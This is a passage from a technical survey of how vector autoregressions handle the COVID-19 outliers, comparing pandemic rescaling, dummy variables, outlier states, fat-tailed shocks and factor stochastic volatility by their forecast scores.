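Lenza and Primiceri's data ended in May 2020 and contained no information about ρ, so they relied on a prior that peaks at 0.8. The table shows how the factor declines from 20 when ρ is 0.8 and at two other values of ρ.

| Months after May 2020 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
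|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The choice of ρ hardly affects the coefficients when the data end in May, but it largely determines the width of the density forecasts. Six months ahead, the shocks are almost nine times as large with ρ at 0.9 as at 0.5.

### How wide the forecasts should be afterwards

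Dropping a month has the same effect on the coefficients as giving it an infinite s, but it also sets s to 1 for every future month, which is the main difference from rescaling. Lenza and Primiceri concluded that dropping the data may be acceptable for estimating coefficients but is inappropriate for forecasting. They showed this with forecasts made in June 2020 that took a consensus path for unemployment as given. The model estimated without the pandemic months had narrow near-term bands for consumption, while the rescaled model had much wider ones and projected a faster rebound.

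Lenza and Primiceri wrote in the abstract of their 2020 paper that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". In the abstract of the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

The weaker wording fits the later evidence better. Some of Schorfheide and Song's results support the original warning, since unemployment fell below the 90 percent band of their July 2020 forecast. But when they compared methods in January and July 2021, the rescaled model had by far the widest bands, and they judged its GDP band unreasonably wide. The estimated ρ was too high for the factor to fade in time. With ρ at 0.8, a factor of 20 in May 2020 would have fallen to 1.8 by July 2021.

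Hartwig's results suggest that the excess width depends on the size of the model. In the quarterly model with six variables, the rescaled volatility declined slowly and the forecast intervals could become extremely wide. With 20 variables, many of which returned to normal quickly, volatility fell at once to a moderate level.

The choice of score matters here too. If a forecaster must choose between s = 1 and s = 6 for November 2020, and one of the two is right, the log score penalizes the two possible mistakes very differently. Using 1 when the true value is 6 gives 70 percent intervals that contain only 14 percent of outcomes, and lowers the expected log score by 15.7 points relative to the correct forecast. The opposite mistake lowers it by only 1.3 points. On the log score, the wide forecast (s = 6) is the better choice whenever the chance of continued turbulence exceeds about 8 percent.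 The two mistakes worsen the expected CRPS equally, so on that score the wide forecast is better only if turbulence is more likely than not. The wide forecast was sensible under either score in June 2020, but the case for it was much weaker by mid-2021.

Rescaling does less well in comparisons over a longer period. Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, forecast ten US variables from the end of 2020, using quarterly data from 1959 to the third quarter of 2025. The table shows joint log scores for four of their 19 models; higher scores are better.

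| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −15.94 | −17.80 |
| Constant variance with pandemic rescaling | −16.19 | −18.76 |
| One stochastic volatility for all variables | −15.07 | −18.25 |
| Separate stochastic volatility for each variable | −13.21 | −17.11 |

Rescaling the pandemic quarters scored worse than leaving them untreated, by 0.25 points one quarter ahead and 0.96 points one year ahead. The two models' point forecasts were equally accurate one quarter ahead, so the untreated data seem to have done little harm there. This is plausible because quarterly averages smooth the monthly extremes and six decades of data dilute them. If the rescaled model's forecast bands stayed too wide after 2020, that would explain much of the gap in scores.

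The models with stochastic volatility also differ from the first two in other ways, so the table does not isolate its effect. Still, once s has returned to 1, a rescaled model has constant variance again and cannot adapt to later changes in volatility. The evaluation covers only about 19 quarters and begins after the months that rescaling was designed for.

Hartwig's evaluation includes those months, comparing point forecasts for the nine quarters from early 2020 to early 2022. The table shows root mean squared errors for GDP when the prior is based on medians. The random walk is a reference forecast with no estimated coefficients.

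| Model | 6 variables, one quarter | 6 variables, one year | 20 variables, one quarter | 20 variables, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | 9.36 | 30.45 | 6.15 | 4.68 |
| Rescaled | 6.43 | 10.87 | 4.07 | 6.78 |
| Random walk | 3.87 | 5.64 | 3.87 | 5.64 |

Rescaling removed most of the small model's extreme forecast error, although the random walk was still more accurate. In the large model, it improved forecasts one quarter ahead but worsened them one year ahead. The choice of prior mattered about as much as rescaling. Switching to the standard prior, which the pandemic had tightened, cut the large rescaled model's one-year error for GDP from 6.78 to 3.44 but raised its error for consumer price inflation from 1.56 to 2.35. Hartwig rates the large rescaled model as the most accurate overall but considers the results only suggestive because the evaluation was so short.

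*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses parameters estimated on data through 2019, treats the pandemic outliers as missing when standardizing the series, and then applies a quarterly version of the rescaling to estimate how volatility changed.

### Dummy variables with a prior

A dummy variable for April 2020 equals 1 in that month and 0 in all others. Its coefficient shifts the equation's intercept for that month alone, so with no restriction it can absorb the whole surprise and keep it from affecting the other coefficients. The first version of *Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) added one such variable for each month from March to August 2020. The 2023 version adds a prior that pulls these shifts toward zero, and a parameter φ sets how strongly. At φ = 0 the dummies absorb the surprises completely, much as if the months had been dropped. As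 φ becomes very large, the shifts go to zero and the months are treated as ordinary data.

The algebra for one month is short. Let e be the month's surprise before any shift and d the shift. The estimation minimizes

(e − d)² + φ² d²

which gives d = e/(1 + φ²). Substituting this back leaves e² × φ²/(1 + φ²), so the month keeps a share φ²/(1 + φ²) of its normal weight. In an eight-variable monthly model estimated on data from 1975 to 2022, Cascaldi-Garcia found that φ = 0.05 fitted best among the values tried. The share is then about 1/400, the same as under Lenza and Primiceri's method with s = 20. This explains why the two methods, and Schorfheide and Song's, produced very similar responses to a credit shock in that model. The dummies allow each variable its own shift in each month, but with a single φ they reduce the weight of all variables equally, as the common factor does.

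Keeping a little of the signal from the pandemic months can help. Cascaldi-Garcia simulated data with sudden shocks of 5 to 20 standard deviations. For the variable with the largest shock, the estimated range missed the true coefficient under the ordinary prior and nearly missed it when dummies absorbed all of the signal. With the best-fitting φ, 0.075, the range included it.

The six months make up about 1 percent of the 1975-2022 sample, yet they changed the outlook noticeably. As of December 2022, the model without dummies projected that unemployment would reach about 4.5 percent by the end of 2023 and that employment would fall. With dummies, it projected that unemployment would rise only to about 4 percent and that employment would be nearly flat, with narrower bands for both. But the dummies are zero after August 2020 and imply no extra volatility afterwards, so Lenza and Primiceri's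 objection to dropping the data also applies to forecasts made with dummies soon after the shock. The abstract of a February 2024 revision, on the *Pandemic Priors* web page, reports more accurate forecasts than alternative methods produce.

Cascaldi-Garcia also checked whether other periods needed dummies by comparing the model's fit with and without them in every six-month window since 1975. Adding dummies came closer to improving the fit around the recessions of 1980 and 2008, but it did so only for windows that included the start of the pandemic. Dummies would therefore have helped little in the financial crisis.

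### Using health data

Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, regards the pandemic as a health event with economic consequences, and therefore as a new source of shocks rather than a larger version of the old ones. Without adjustment, an index of US real activity would have been 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in the financial crisis. A standard correction for outliers still left it 13 standard deviations below its mean.

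Ng regressed each economic series on the monthly growth of hospital admissions, positive tests or deaths, and subtracted the part that these indicators explained. The growth rates capture how sudden the outbreak was. New positive tests rose from 16 in February 2020 to almost 200,000 in March, a log change of 9.4. December had seven times as many new positive tests as April, but the log change from November was only 0.35, and real activity had recovered by then.

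The result depends on how much of the spring collapse is attributed to the economy rather than the virus. Of the four versions Ng tried, only the one that attributed March entirely to the virus and April entirely to the economy showed a sharp drop in adjusted activity in April. After the adjustment, the estimated effects of economic shocks could be similar to those from before 2020, while the effects of a COVID shock were much larger and shorter-lived. Separating the two kinds of shock addresses the error in Schorfheide and Song's May forecast, which projected a lasting slump from a shock that faded quickly.

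The same indicators can serve as extra predictors. Forecasting GDP then requires forecasting infections, and the GDP density should include the uncertainty about infections. Ng had less than a year of pandemic data to estimate the link between the indicators and the economy, and did not test whether the adjustment improved density forecasts of growth or inflation.

### Before anyone has named the date

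None of these methods would have changed a forecast made before the pandemic. At the end of 2019 there were no pandemic months to drop, all the dummies were zero, infections were zero and s was 1.

Lenza and Primiceri's prior for the three monthly factors allows for very large values, with a probability of 1 in 17 that a factor exceeds 17 and 1 in 70 that it exceeds 70. But the prior applies only once the analyst has declared an emergency, and Lenza and Primiceri noted that a second wave of infections might require extending the model. In a forecast for 2030, the rescaled model gives another collapse like April 2020's practically no chance. To include such an event, a density must allow for an extreme shock in any month, as the outlier states of Carriero and colleagues do.

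## Models that estimate one-period outliers

The outlier state enlarges a shock for one period only. It equals 1 in most months and a larger number in a few. The model estimates from the data which months are outliers, whereas rescaling requires the forecaster to specify them in advance.

In response to the pandemic, Carriero and colleagues added outlier states to a BVAR with stochastic volatility (SV). They took the idea from James Stock and Mark Watson, who had used it in a model of inflation to handle the extreme volatility of the financial crisis.

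### The four models

Three of the models differ only in the formula for the shock v. For a single variable, leaving out the links to other variables, the formulas are

SV: v(t) = √λ(t) × ε(t)

SVO: v(t) = √λ(t) × o(t) × ε(t)

SVO-t: v(t) = √λ(t) × o(t) × q(t) × ε(t)

where ε is a standard normal draw and λ is the variance that drifts as a random walk. The outlier state o equals 1 with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it takes a value between 2 and 20, all equally likely. Each variable has its own outlier states and its own p, which the model estimates. In SVO, the prior for p centres on one outlier every four years, or 1/48 in monthly data, and carries as much weight as ten years of observations.

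The factor q in SVO-t gives the shocks fat tails. Its square follows an inverse-gamma distribution, so q × ε follows a Student-t distribution. This distribution resembles the normal near the centre but gives more probability to large values, especially when its degrees-of-freedom parameter is low. The model estimates that parameter for each variable, between 3 and 40. Because q already allows for frequent moderate surprises, the prior in SVO-t sets the expected frequency of large outliers at only once in ten years.

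The fourth model keeps ordinary SV but treats outliers as missing data. It removes any value that differs from the series median by more than five times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In normally distributed data, that threshold is 6.7 standard deviations. The model then replaces the removed value with its own estimate, which changes the starting point of the forecast. For example, if growth is −33 percent, a model with a coefficient of 0.3 on past growth includes a contribution of −9.9 points in its next forecast. If the missing-data model estimates that growth would normally have been 2 percent, the contribution is 0.6 points.

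A fixed threshold can miss an obvious disruption. The unemployment rate moved sharply in 2020 but never crossed the threshold, because the rule is based on the level of the series and not on how surprising a change was. A value can also gain or lose its outlier status as later data arrive.

### What an outlier state costs and when it pays

Suppose a shock has a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary months and p is 1/48. The table shows the log score (higher is better) for outcomes at various distances from the centre of the forecast. The Student-t columns are for distributions with 10 and 3 degrees of freedom.

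| Distance from centre | Normal | With outlier state | Student-t, 10 | Student-t, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.44 | −1.47 | −1.58 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.92 | −2.79 | −2.70 |
| 4 | −8.9 | −7.0 | −6.2 | −4.7 |
| 16 | −128.9 | −8.5 | −19.0 | −9.9 |

The outlier state lowers the score by about 0.02 points in an ordinary month and raises it by 120 points in a month with a 16-standard-deviation outcome. One such month outweighs more than 6,000 ordinary ones. Over 40 years without an outlier, the total loss would be less than 10 points.

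The Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom scores better than the outlier state for moderate surprises, at distances of 2 to 4, but worse near the centre and at a distance of 16. If the shocks are normal, it lowers the score by about 0.07 points a month on average, compared with 0.014 for the outlier state. Combining the two, as in SVO-t, improves the score for moderate surprises but increases the loss in quiet months.

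The same densities determine the probability, once a shock has been observed, that it was an outlier. In this example the probability is 2 percent for a shock of 2 standard deviations, 17 percent for one of 3 and 85 percent for one of 4. In the full model, a lasting rise in λ could also explain a large shock, and data from the following months help distinguish the two explanations. As with rescaling, a month with a large outlier state has little influence on the coefficient estimates.

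The upper limit of 20 was chosen partly with hindsight. Chan notes in his review of these models that Stock and Watson's range ended at 10, and that Carriero and colleagues doubled it because of the pandemic data. In the example, the narrower range would have lowered the score for a value 16 standard deviations out by only 1 point, to −9.5. For a value 50 standard deviations out, it would have lowered the score from −12.9 to −22.7, compared with −1,251 for the normal distribution. Most of the protection therefore comes from including an outlier state, rather than from raising its upper limit.

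### Payroll forecasts from April 2020

Carriero and colleagues used 16 monthly US series from March 1959 to March 2021, including income, consumption, employment, prices, stock returns and bond yields. They re-estimated each model every month on an expanding sample, but took all the data from the April 2021 vintage. They therefore made their forecasts for 2020 in retrospect, using figures that statisticians had since revised.

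The models gave similar densities for most variables in January 2020, but their forecasts for May differed widely once the data included April's record fall in payroll employment. The constant-variance model's median forecast for payroll growth was −136 percent at an annual rate, a further fall of about 11 percent in one month. (Growth rates computed from logarithms can fall below −100 percent.) The medians from SV and SVO-t were −17.8 and −20.1 percent, which are monthly falls of about 1.5 and 1.7 percent. Payrolls rose in May, so all three medians had the wrong sign, but the models with changing volatility missed by far less.

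The SV and SVO-t forecasts differed much more in width than in centre. In early 2020, every model estimated the standard deviation of payroll shocks at below 10 percentage points at an annual rate. With the April data, the SV estimate jumped to nearly 60, and the model treated the whole rise as lasting. The SVO-t estimate jumped to about 90, but that model treated most of it as a one-month outlier, and the lasting part peaked at about 12. The SV bands for the following months were therefore much wider than the SVO-t bands, and typically wider even than those from the constant-variance model.

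Volatility rose least in the missing-data model, peaking at about 8. Carriero and colleagues compared the model with SVO-t from September 2020 to March 2021 and found that its bands were usually narrower. For unemployment, however, they were wider in September and December, possibly because the threshold had left the extreme unemployment figures in the data. An SV model with a separate dummy variable for every month since March 2020 produced even tighter densities.

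Carriero and colleagues considered the SVO-t bands more reasonable but called this a subjective assessment. The choice is less obvious under the log score, which penalizes densities that are too narrow more than those that are too wide. Forecasting a standard deviation of 60 when the right one is 12 lowers the score by 1.1 points on average, while forecasting 12 when the right one is 60 lowers it by 10.4. Even a modest chance of continued turbulence was therefore a reason to prefer the wide SV bands.

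### Log scores since 1975

The next table gives log Bayes factors relative to the SV model for one-month-ahead joint forecasts of all 16 variables. Positive numbers favour the model in the column heading. Carriero and colleagues date a forecast by the last month of data it uses, so the pandemic window begins with the forecast for April 2020.

| Forecasts made in | SVO | SVO-t | Missing data | Constant variance |
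|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975-1984 | +33.2 | +8.3 | +17.4 | −250.0 |
| 1985-2007 | −9.7 | −41.9 | −6.6 | −385.4 |
| 2008-2014 | +29.5 | +21.5 | −56.3 | −236.4 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | +232.6 | +225.3 | −739.5 | −8,167.4 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 only | −1.4 | +3.2 | −66.2 | −617.9 |
| Whole period, January 1975 to February 2021 | +334.8 | +244.1 | −782.8 | −9,200.0 |

SVO scored best in the turbulent periods and only slightly worse than plain SV in the calm period of 1985-2007, when it lost about 0.04 points a month for all 16 variables together. That is much less than 16 times the loss in the example above, probably because individual series had occasional outliers even in calm years. Real income is the clearest case, with an estimated outlier probability of 3.2 percent a month in the SVO model, compared with about 0.3 to 1.1 percent for the other variables. Industrial production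 had an outlier as early as December 1959, when output rebounded after a steel strike.

Twelve months of the pandemic account for 92 percent of SVO-t's gain over SV since 1975 and 69 percent of SVO's. Subtracting the row for July onward shows that nearly all of the pandemic gain came from four forecasts, made from March to June 2020. After that, SV scored about as well as the outlier models, even though its volatility estimates for payrolls were still around 20 in the autumn.

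The case for SVO-t looked weak before the pandemic. At the end of 2014, SVO-t was 12 points behind plain SV (the sum of the first three rows), because its losses in the calm years exceeded its gains in the other two periods. SVO was 53 points ahead of SV. By the forecast made in February 2020, SVO-t led SV by 19 points and SVO led it by 102. SVO's advantage therefore did not depend on the pandemic, although the pandemic more than tripled it.

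The evidence on the financial crisis is less precise. SVO's gain averages 0.35 points a month over 2008-2014, but most of those 84 months came after the recession, and the table does not show how much of the gain came from the collapse in late 2008. A model that treats a large shock as temporary may also widen its densities too slowly when bad months follow one another, as they did then.

The missing-data model did worst of the models with changing volatility because, after it removes an extreme value, its volatility estimate stays low and its forecast assumes that no further outliers will occur. That assumption failed repeatedly in the spring of 2020, and the model lost 673 points relative to SV over the four forecasts from March to June. Before 1985, when extreme observations were more isolated, the same treatment had gained 17 points.

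A related weakness of the outlier models is that they assume outliers are independent from month to month. With a monthly outlier probability p of 1/48, the chance that one variable has outliers in three given consecutive months is about 1 in 110,000, yet the pandemic brought several extreme months in a row. Carriero and colleagues considered letting outliers persist, but note that short macroeconomic samples make it hard to distinguish persistent outliers from a lasting rise in volatility.

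The order of the equations seems to matter little in SVO, although it can affect densities in this kind of model. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated SVO with 640 random orderings at each of four dates, three of them between December 2019 and April 2020, and found only small differences in the forecasts.

### Why the CRPS comparison supports SVO-t

Carriero and colleagues recommend SVO-t, although SVO has better log scores. They base this on the CRPS of forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, at horizons of up to 24 months. The table shows the CRPS of SVO-t divided by that of SV for some of the variables, so values below 1 favour SVO-t.

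| Variable | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real income | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Industrial production | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Payroll employment | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Stock prices (S&P 500) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Consumer prices (PCE index) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

One month ahead, the two models forecast almost equally well. Two years ahead, SVO-t lowers the CRPS by up to 15 percent. The gain is largest for real income, the series most prone to outliers. Point forecasts are about equally accurate for most variables and horizons, so the improvement comes mainly from the width and shape of the densities.

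A likely reason is that an SV model without outlier states can fit isolated spikes only by moving λ. This raises the estimated variance φ of the monthly changes in log volatility, which widens the forecast densities more at longer horizons. The expected variance of a shock h months ahead is exp(hφ/2) times its current level, so the typical shock in two years is 35 percent larger than today's if φ is 0.05 and 6 percent larger if φ is 0.01. If outlier states and fat tails account for the spikes, φ can be smaller and the long-horizon densities narrower.

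The two comparisons also cover different forecasts. The log Bayes factors evaluate one-month-ahead forecasts and include the pandemic, when SVO benefited from assigning slightly more probability to the far tails than the other models did. The CRPS results exclude the pandemic, and the gains appear mostly at long horizons. SVO-t also had a modest advantage over SVO at those horizons, and that advantage decided the recommendation. Someone who mainly wants to guard against a collapse next month would have more reason to choose SVO.

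### Separate outliers or one for the whole economy

The pandemic hit many series at once, so a single outlier state for all variables might seem more natural. It would also make joint outliers more probable. With p at 1/48, the low prior probability of each separate outlier lowers the log score by about 3.9 points, so ten simultaneous outliers lower it by about 39 points, while a common outlier lowers it by only 3.9.

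Carriero and colleagues tried an outlier state common to all variables and found no advantage. They estimated virtually no outliers before the pandemic and then a run of them from March to June 2020. A common state is poorly suited to an event such as the steel strike because it would also have to enlarge that month's shocks to stock prices and bond yields.

Chan (2021), in *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs*, nevertheless found that models with a common outlier state did better than models without one, even in data that stop at the end of 2019. He compared models of 7, 15 and 30 quarterly US variables by their log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the density that a model and its prior assigned to the entire sample. It equals the sum of one-step log scores from the first observation onward, including the early years, when the prior largely determines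 the forecasts.

| Number of variables | SV | SV with a common outlier state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2,315 | −2,306 | 9 |
| 15 | −6,443 | −6,386 | 57 |
| 30 | −11,382 | −11,255 | 127 |

The results are compatible because Chan compared a common outlier state with none, while Carriero and colleagues compared it with separate outlier states. Chan also used a prior under which outliers were expected in one quarter out of 16. Both studies find that unusual observations were common enough before 2020 to justify adding an outlier state to a model with drifting volatility.

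But other choices can matter more. In Chan's 15-variable SV model, allowing the prior to shrink the effects of other variables' past values more strongly than those of a variable's own past raised the log marginal likelihood by 177 points, about three times the gain from the outlier state. These figures measure fit over the whole period, so they do not show whether the gains came from recessions or from isolated events.

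### Fat tails without outlier states

Before the pandemic, researchers more often used Student-t shocks to allow for extreme values. Hartwig reports that Ching-Wai Chiu, Haroon Mumtaz and Gábor Pintér found in 2017 that fat tails and SV both improved a VAR's fit and forecasts, but that SV was more important. But in Clark and Ravazzolo's results, described earlier, adding fat tails to SV left the CRPS of their US forecasts almost unchanged.

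Fat tails also affect a model's forecasts after a crisis. Hartwig cites several studies in which models with both features treated the financial crisis more as a rare event than as a lasting rise in volatility. This makes later forecasts narrower.

His own comparison shows how the pandemic changed the relative value of the two features. He used quarterly US data starting in late 1988 and models in which a single factor scales the shocks to all variables. The factor is independent from quarter to quarter with Student-t shocks and changes gradually with common SV. The table gives each model's gain in log marginal likelihood over a model with constant variance and normal shocks. All the models use six variables and his median-based prior.

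| Shocks | Data to the end of 2019 | Data to early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t | 11.1 | 228.1 |
| Common SV | 43.3 | 248.4 |
| Both | 45.2 | 256.7 |

Before the pandemic, common SV improved forecasts about four times as much as fat tails (Student-t shocks) did, and adding fat tails to common SV gained only 2 more points. The nine pandemic quarters added roughly 217 points to the gain from fat tails and 205 to the gain from common SV. Either feature alone prevented most of the loss in forecast performance, but the model with both still performed best. In that model, common volatility stayed almost flat through 2020, while the tails became much fatter, with the estimated degrees of freedom falling from around 10 to around 3.5.

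Fat tails would have helped less in real time than the later, lower estimate suggests. A forecaster in early 2020 would have had an estimate near 10 degrees of freedom. In the single-variable example above, this gives a log score of −19.0 for a value 16 standard deviations out, compared with −9.9 for 3 degrees of freedom. Even the higher estimate would have avoided most of the normal distribution's loss, but the outlier state scores −8.5 and does not depend on the estimate falling first.

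In Hartwig's pandemic evaluation, the choice among outlier-resistant models hardly affected point forecasts. The six-variable model's root mean squared error for GDP one quarter ahead was 9.36 with constant variance, 5.67 with Student-t shocks, 5.68 with common SV and 5.97 with both. With 20 variables, the three outlier-resistant models had errors of 4.34, 4.44 and 4.51. Hartwig concludes that the choice among these models matters less when they use many variables. However, point errors from nine quarters cannot be used to judge which model's densities had the right width, and the models differ most in width.

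Bobeica and Hartwig (2023), in *The COVID-19 shock and challenges for inflation modelling*, found that the pandemic data strongly changed the estimated coefficients of a VAR for euro area inflation and led to some implausible projections. Fat-tailed shocks can keep an extreme quarter from distorting the coefficients, but they add no information about where inflation is heading. Using them improved the forecasts, though the sizeable gains came from information outside the model. Ertl, Fortin and Hlouskova (2024), in *Inflation forecasting in turbulent times*, give the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters as an example of such information and note that Bobeica and Hartwig also recommended larger models with tighter priors.

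The post-2020 comparison by Shang and colleagues, described earlier, shows how fat tails performed once the most extreme quarters had passed. It includes eight pairs of models that differ only in whether the shocks are normal or Student-t. The table gives the change in the joint log score from switching to Student-t shocks. A positive number means the model with fat tails scored better.

| Volatility in the model | Pairs | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
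|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | +0.97 and +1.76 | +1.02 and +1.34 |
| Stochastic | 6 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.52 to +0.47 |

Fat tails helped considerably in models with constant variance, probably because they partly made up for the missing changes in volatility. In models that already had stochastic volatility (SV), fat tails lowered the one-quarter score in all six pairs and the one-year score in four. Shang and colleagues report that Student-t models scored better on average, but their average for models with normal shocks includes more of the poorly performing models without SV.

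The losses with SV are small, at most 0.25 points a quarter across ten variables at the shorter horizon. The evaluation begins just after the quarters in which fat tails would have helped most, so it measures how much they worsen forecasts in less extreme times. The losses are close to what Carriero and colleagues found for SVO-t in 1985-2007, about 0.15 points a month across 16 variables.

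## Common factors and uncertainty that shifts the forecast mean

Crises make many economic series volatile at the same time. A large model can use this by letting one or a few common factors drive the volatility of all its variables. Some models also let volatility shift the forecast mean, so that higher uncertainty itself lowers expected output.

### One volatility for everything, or a few factors

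Chan recounts that Andrea Carriero, Todd Clark and Massimiliano Marcellino estimated the volatility of 14 US series separately and found that one common component explained about 66 percent of the variation. They therefore proposed common stochastic volatility, which scales all the shocks together:

covariance matrix of the shocks at t = exp(h(t)) × Σ

where h is a log volatility that changes gradually and Σ is a fixed matrix. Every variable helps to estimate h, so the model can react quickly to a general upheaval. But all variances must rise and fall in proportion, and the correlations between shocks never change.

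Factor stochastic volatility is more flexible. It splits the shock v to variable i into a common part and a part specific to that variable:

v(i,t) = L(i) f(t) + u(i,t)

variance of v(i,t) = L(i)² g(t) + d(i,t)

where f is a common factor with variance g, the loading L(i) sets how strongly variable i responds to it, and d is the variance of the specific part u. Both g and d drift over time.

Suppose two variables have loadings of 1 on a common factor and specific variances of 3. When the factor's variance is 1, each shock has a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.25. If the factor's variance rises to 9, the standard deviations rise to about 3.5 and the correlation to 0.75. The chance that both shocks are negative rises from 29 to 38 percent. Under common volatility, the same increase in standard deviations would leave that chance at 29 percent.

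Factors also reduce the number of parameters. A fixed covariance matrix for 20 variables has 210 free parameters, while a version with three factors has 83. The forecasts need not depend on the order of the variables, either. In *Large Bayesian VARs with Factor Stochastic Volatility*, Chan, Eisenstat and Yu (2022) found conditions under which the data identify the factors regardless of how the variables are ordered. With 20 variables, these conditions allow up to nine factors. Chan notes that these models are common in finance but still rare in large macroeconomic VARs.

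### How uncertainty enters the mean

In a volatility-in-mean model, the size of a variable's shocks also appears in the equation for its level. Leaving out constants, the version used by Hiraki and colleagues is

y(t) = effects of past data + L f(t) + β σ(t) + σ(t) ε(t)

f(t) = ψ f(t−1) + factor shock

where σ is the standard deviation of the variable's specific shocks and ε is a standard normal draw. If β is negative, higher uncertainty lowers the expected value of y. The parameter ψ sets how much of the factor carries over to the next quarter. With persistent factors, the model estimates ψ. With static factors, ψ is zero.

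For example, a growth forecast with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points implies a 16 percent chance of a contraction. Doubling the standard deviation raises the chance to 31 percent. If β is −0.5, the mean also falls to 1 percent, and the chance rises to 40 percent.

Hiraki and colleagues estimated clearly negative effects for seven of their 20 US series, all measures of real activity such as GDP, consumption and employment. They found no such effect for prices or interest rates. The effect on GDP is small, however. With each series scaled to a standard deviation of 1, β for GDP is −0.19 and the typical σ is about 0.44. Doubling σ from that level lowers expected growth by only 0.08 standard deviations, and a fivefold increase lowers it by a third of a standard deviation.

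In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Stochastic Volatility in Mean VARs*, Cross, Hou and colleagues (2021) let every volatility in the model affect every variable. Uncertainty about interest rates, for example, can then directly lower expected growth.

In large models, estimates of how uncertainty affects the economy can depend on the order of the variables. In *Investigating Economic Uncertainty Using Stochastic Volatility in Mean VARs* (2022; journal version 2025), Davidson, Hou and Koop used 43 monthly US series, with separate common volatilities for macroeconomic and financial variables. When they linked the shocks through a triangular matrix and put the macroeconomic variables first, neither kind of uncertainty seemed to harm the economy. When they reversed the order, financial uncertainty had a large but imprecisely estimated effect.

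Using a version of the model that does not depend on the order of the variables, Davidson and colleagues found that financial uncertainty lowers activity more than macroeconomic uncertainty does. Their results also suggest that 30-variable models overstate the effect of macroeconomic uncertainty. They studied these effects within the sample and did not compare forecasts, but their results imply that an arbitrary ordering in a large in-mean model could move the centre of a forecast as well as change its width.

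### Persistent and static factors in three periods

Hiraki and colleagues forecast 20 quarterly US series from the start of 2000 to the third quarter of 2024. They re-estimate each model every quarter on data going back to 1960, and appear to have used a single later vintage of the data. Their benchmark is a 20-variable VAR with a separate stochastic volatility for each variable.

All eight rival models have three factors, which roughly represent real activity, prices, and monetary and financial conditions. They differ in whether the factors are persistent or static, whether the model includes the in-mean term, and whether it allows for leverage, meaning that an unexpected fall in a factor can be linked to a rise in its volatility.

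The table shows the percentage by which the factor models reduced squared one-quarter-ahead forecast errors relative to the benchmark. Negative numbers mean larger errors. Both models include leverage but not the in-mean term. The crisis windows are 2008-2009 and 2020-2021, and "normal" is the other 83 quarters, which include the 2001 recession and the high inflation of 2022.

| Variable | Persistent, normal | Persistent, 2008-2009 | Persistent, 2020-2021 | Static, normal | Static, 2008-2009 | Static, 2020-2021 |
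|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +7 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −122 | +6 |
| Industrial production | −23 | −6 | −25 | −61 | −88 | +7 |
| Unemployment rate | −11 | −7 | −15 | −11 | −94 | −14 |
| Consumer prices (PCE index) | −7 | +6 | +31 | +7 | +6 | +16 |
| Hourly earnings | +5 | +43 | +22 | +4 | −6 | +14 |
| Federal funds rate | −32 | +57 | +46 | −48 | +49 | +58 |
| Three-month Treasury spread | +35 | +67 | +83 | +31 | +58 | +86 |
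| Series with smaller errors than the benchmark, of 20 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 13 |

Persistent factors beat the benchmark for 15 series in normal times and in the financial crisis, but for only 9 in the pandemic. Static factors did best in the pandemic. For GDP, static factors more than doubled the benchmark's squared errors in 2008-2009 and reduced them slightly in 2020-2021.

The difference in persistence suggests why. Suppose the real-activity factor falls to −8 and ψ is 0.6. The persistent model forecasts −4.8 for the next quarter, while the static model forecasts zero. If the slump continues and the factor is −5, the persistent model misses by 0.2 and the static one by 5. If activity rebounds and the factor jumps to +8, the persistent model misses by 12.8 and the static one by 8. Bad quarters followed one another in 2008-2009, whereas in 2020 the estimated real-activity factor collapsed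 and then rose sharply in the third quarter.

In the financial crisis, the benchmark forecast GDP, industrial production and unemployment better than either factor model, even with persistent factors. The benchmark already uses each variable's past values to project how long a slump will last. The factor models' gains came mainly from interest rates, spreads, earnings and housing. Eight quarters are too few to establish most of these differences statistically.

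For the federal funds rate, the results also reversed between horizons. One quarter ahead, persistent factors did badly in normal times and well in the financial crisis. One year ahead, they reduced squared errors by 45 percent in normal times and 22 percent in the pandemic but increased them by 85 percent in the financial crisis. Hiraki and colleagues point to the zero lower bound, the floor that interest rates reached in late 2008, as one reason gains can shrink at longer horizons.

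For GDP one year ahead, persistent factors lowered squared errors by 28 percent in normal times but raised them by about 5 percent in each crisis. (The supplement prints the one-quarter figure of −15.64 again for the financial crisis, but its comparisons with other models imply about −5.)

### Log scores by variable and horizon

All these percentages measure point accuracy. But Hiraki and colleagues also conclude, based on model confidence sets and running log scores, that in crises their factor models provide "a more accurate characterization of the entire predictive density".

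They discuss the running log scores for eight series, none of which measures output or employment: three price indexes, hourly earnings, the federal funds rate and three interest rate spreads. They chose the spreads partly because the factor models had forecast them well.

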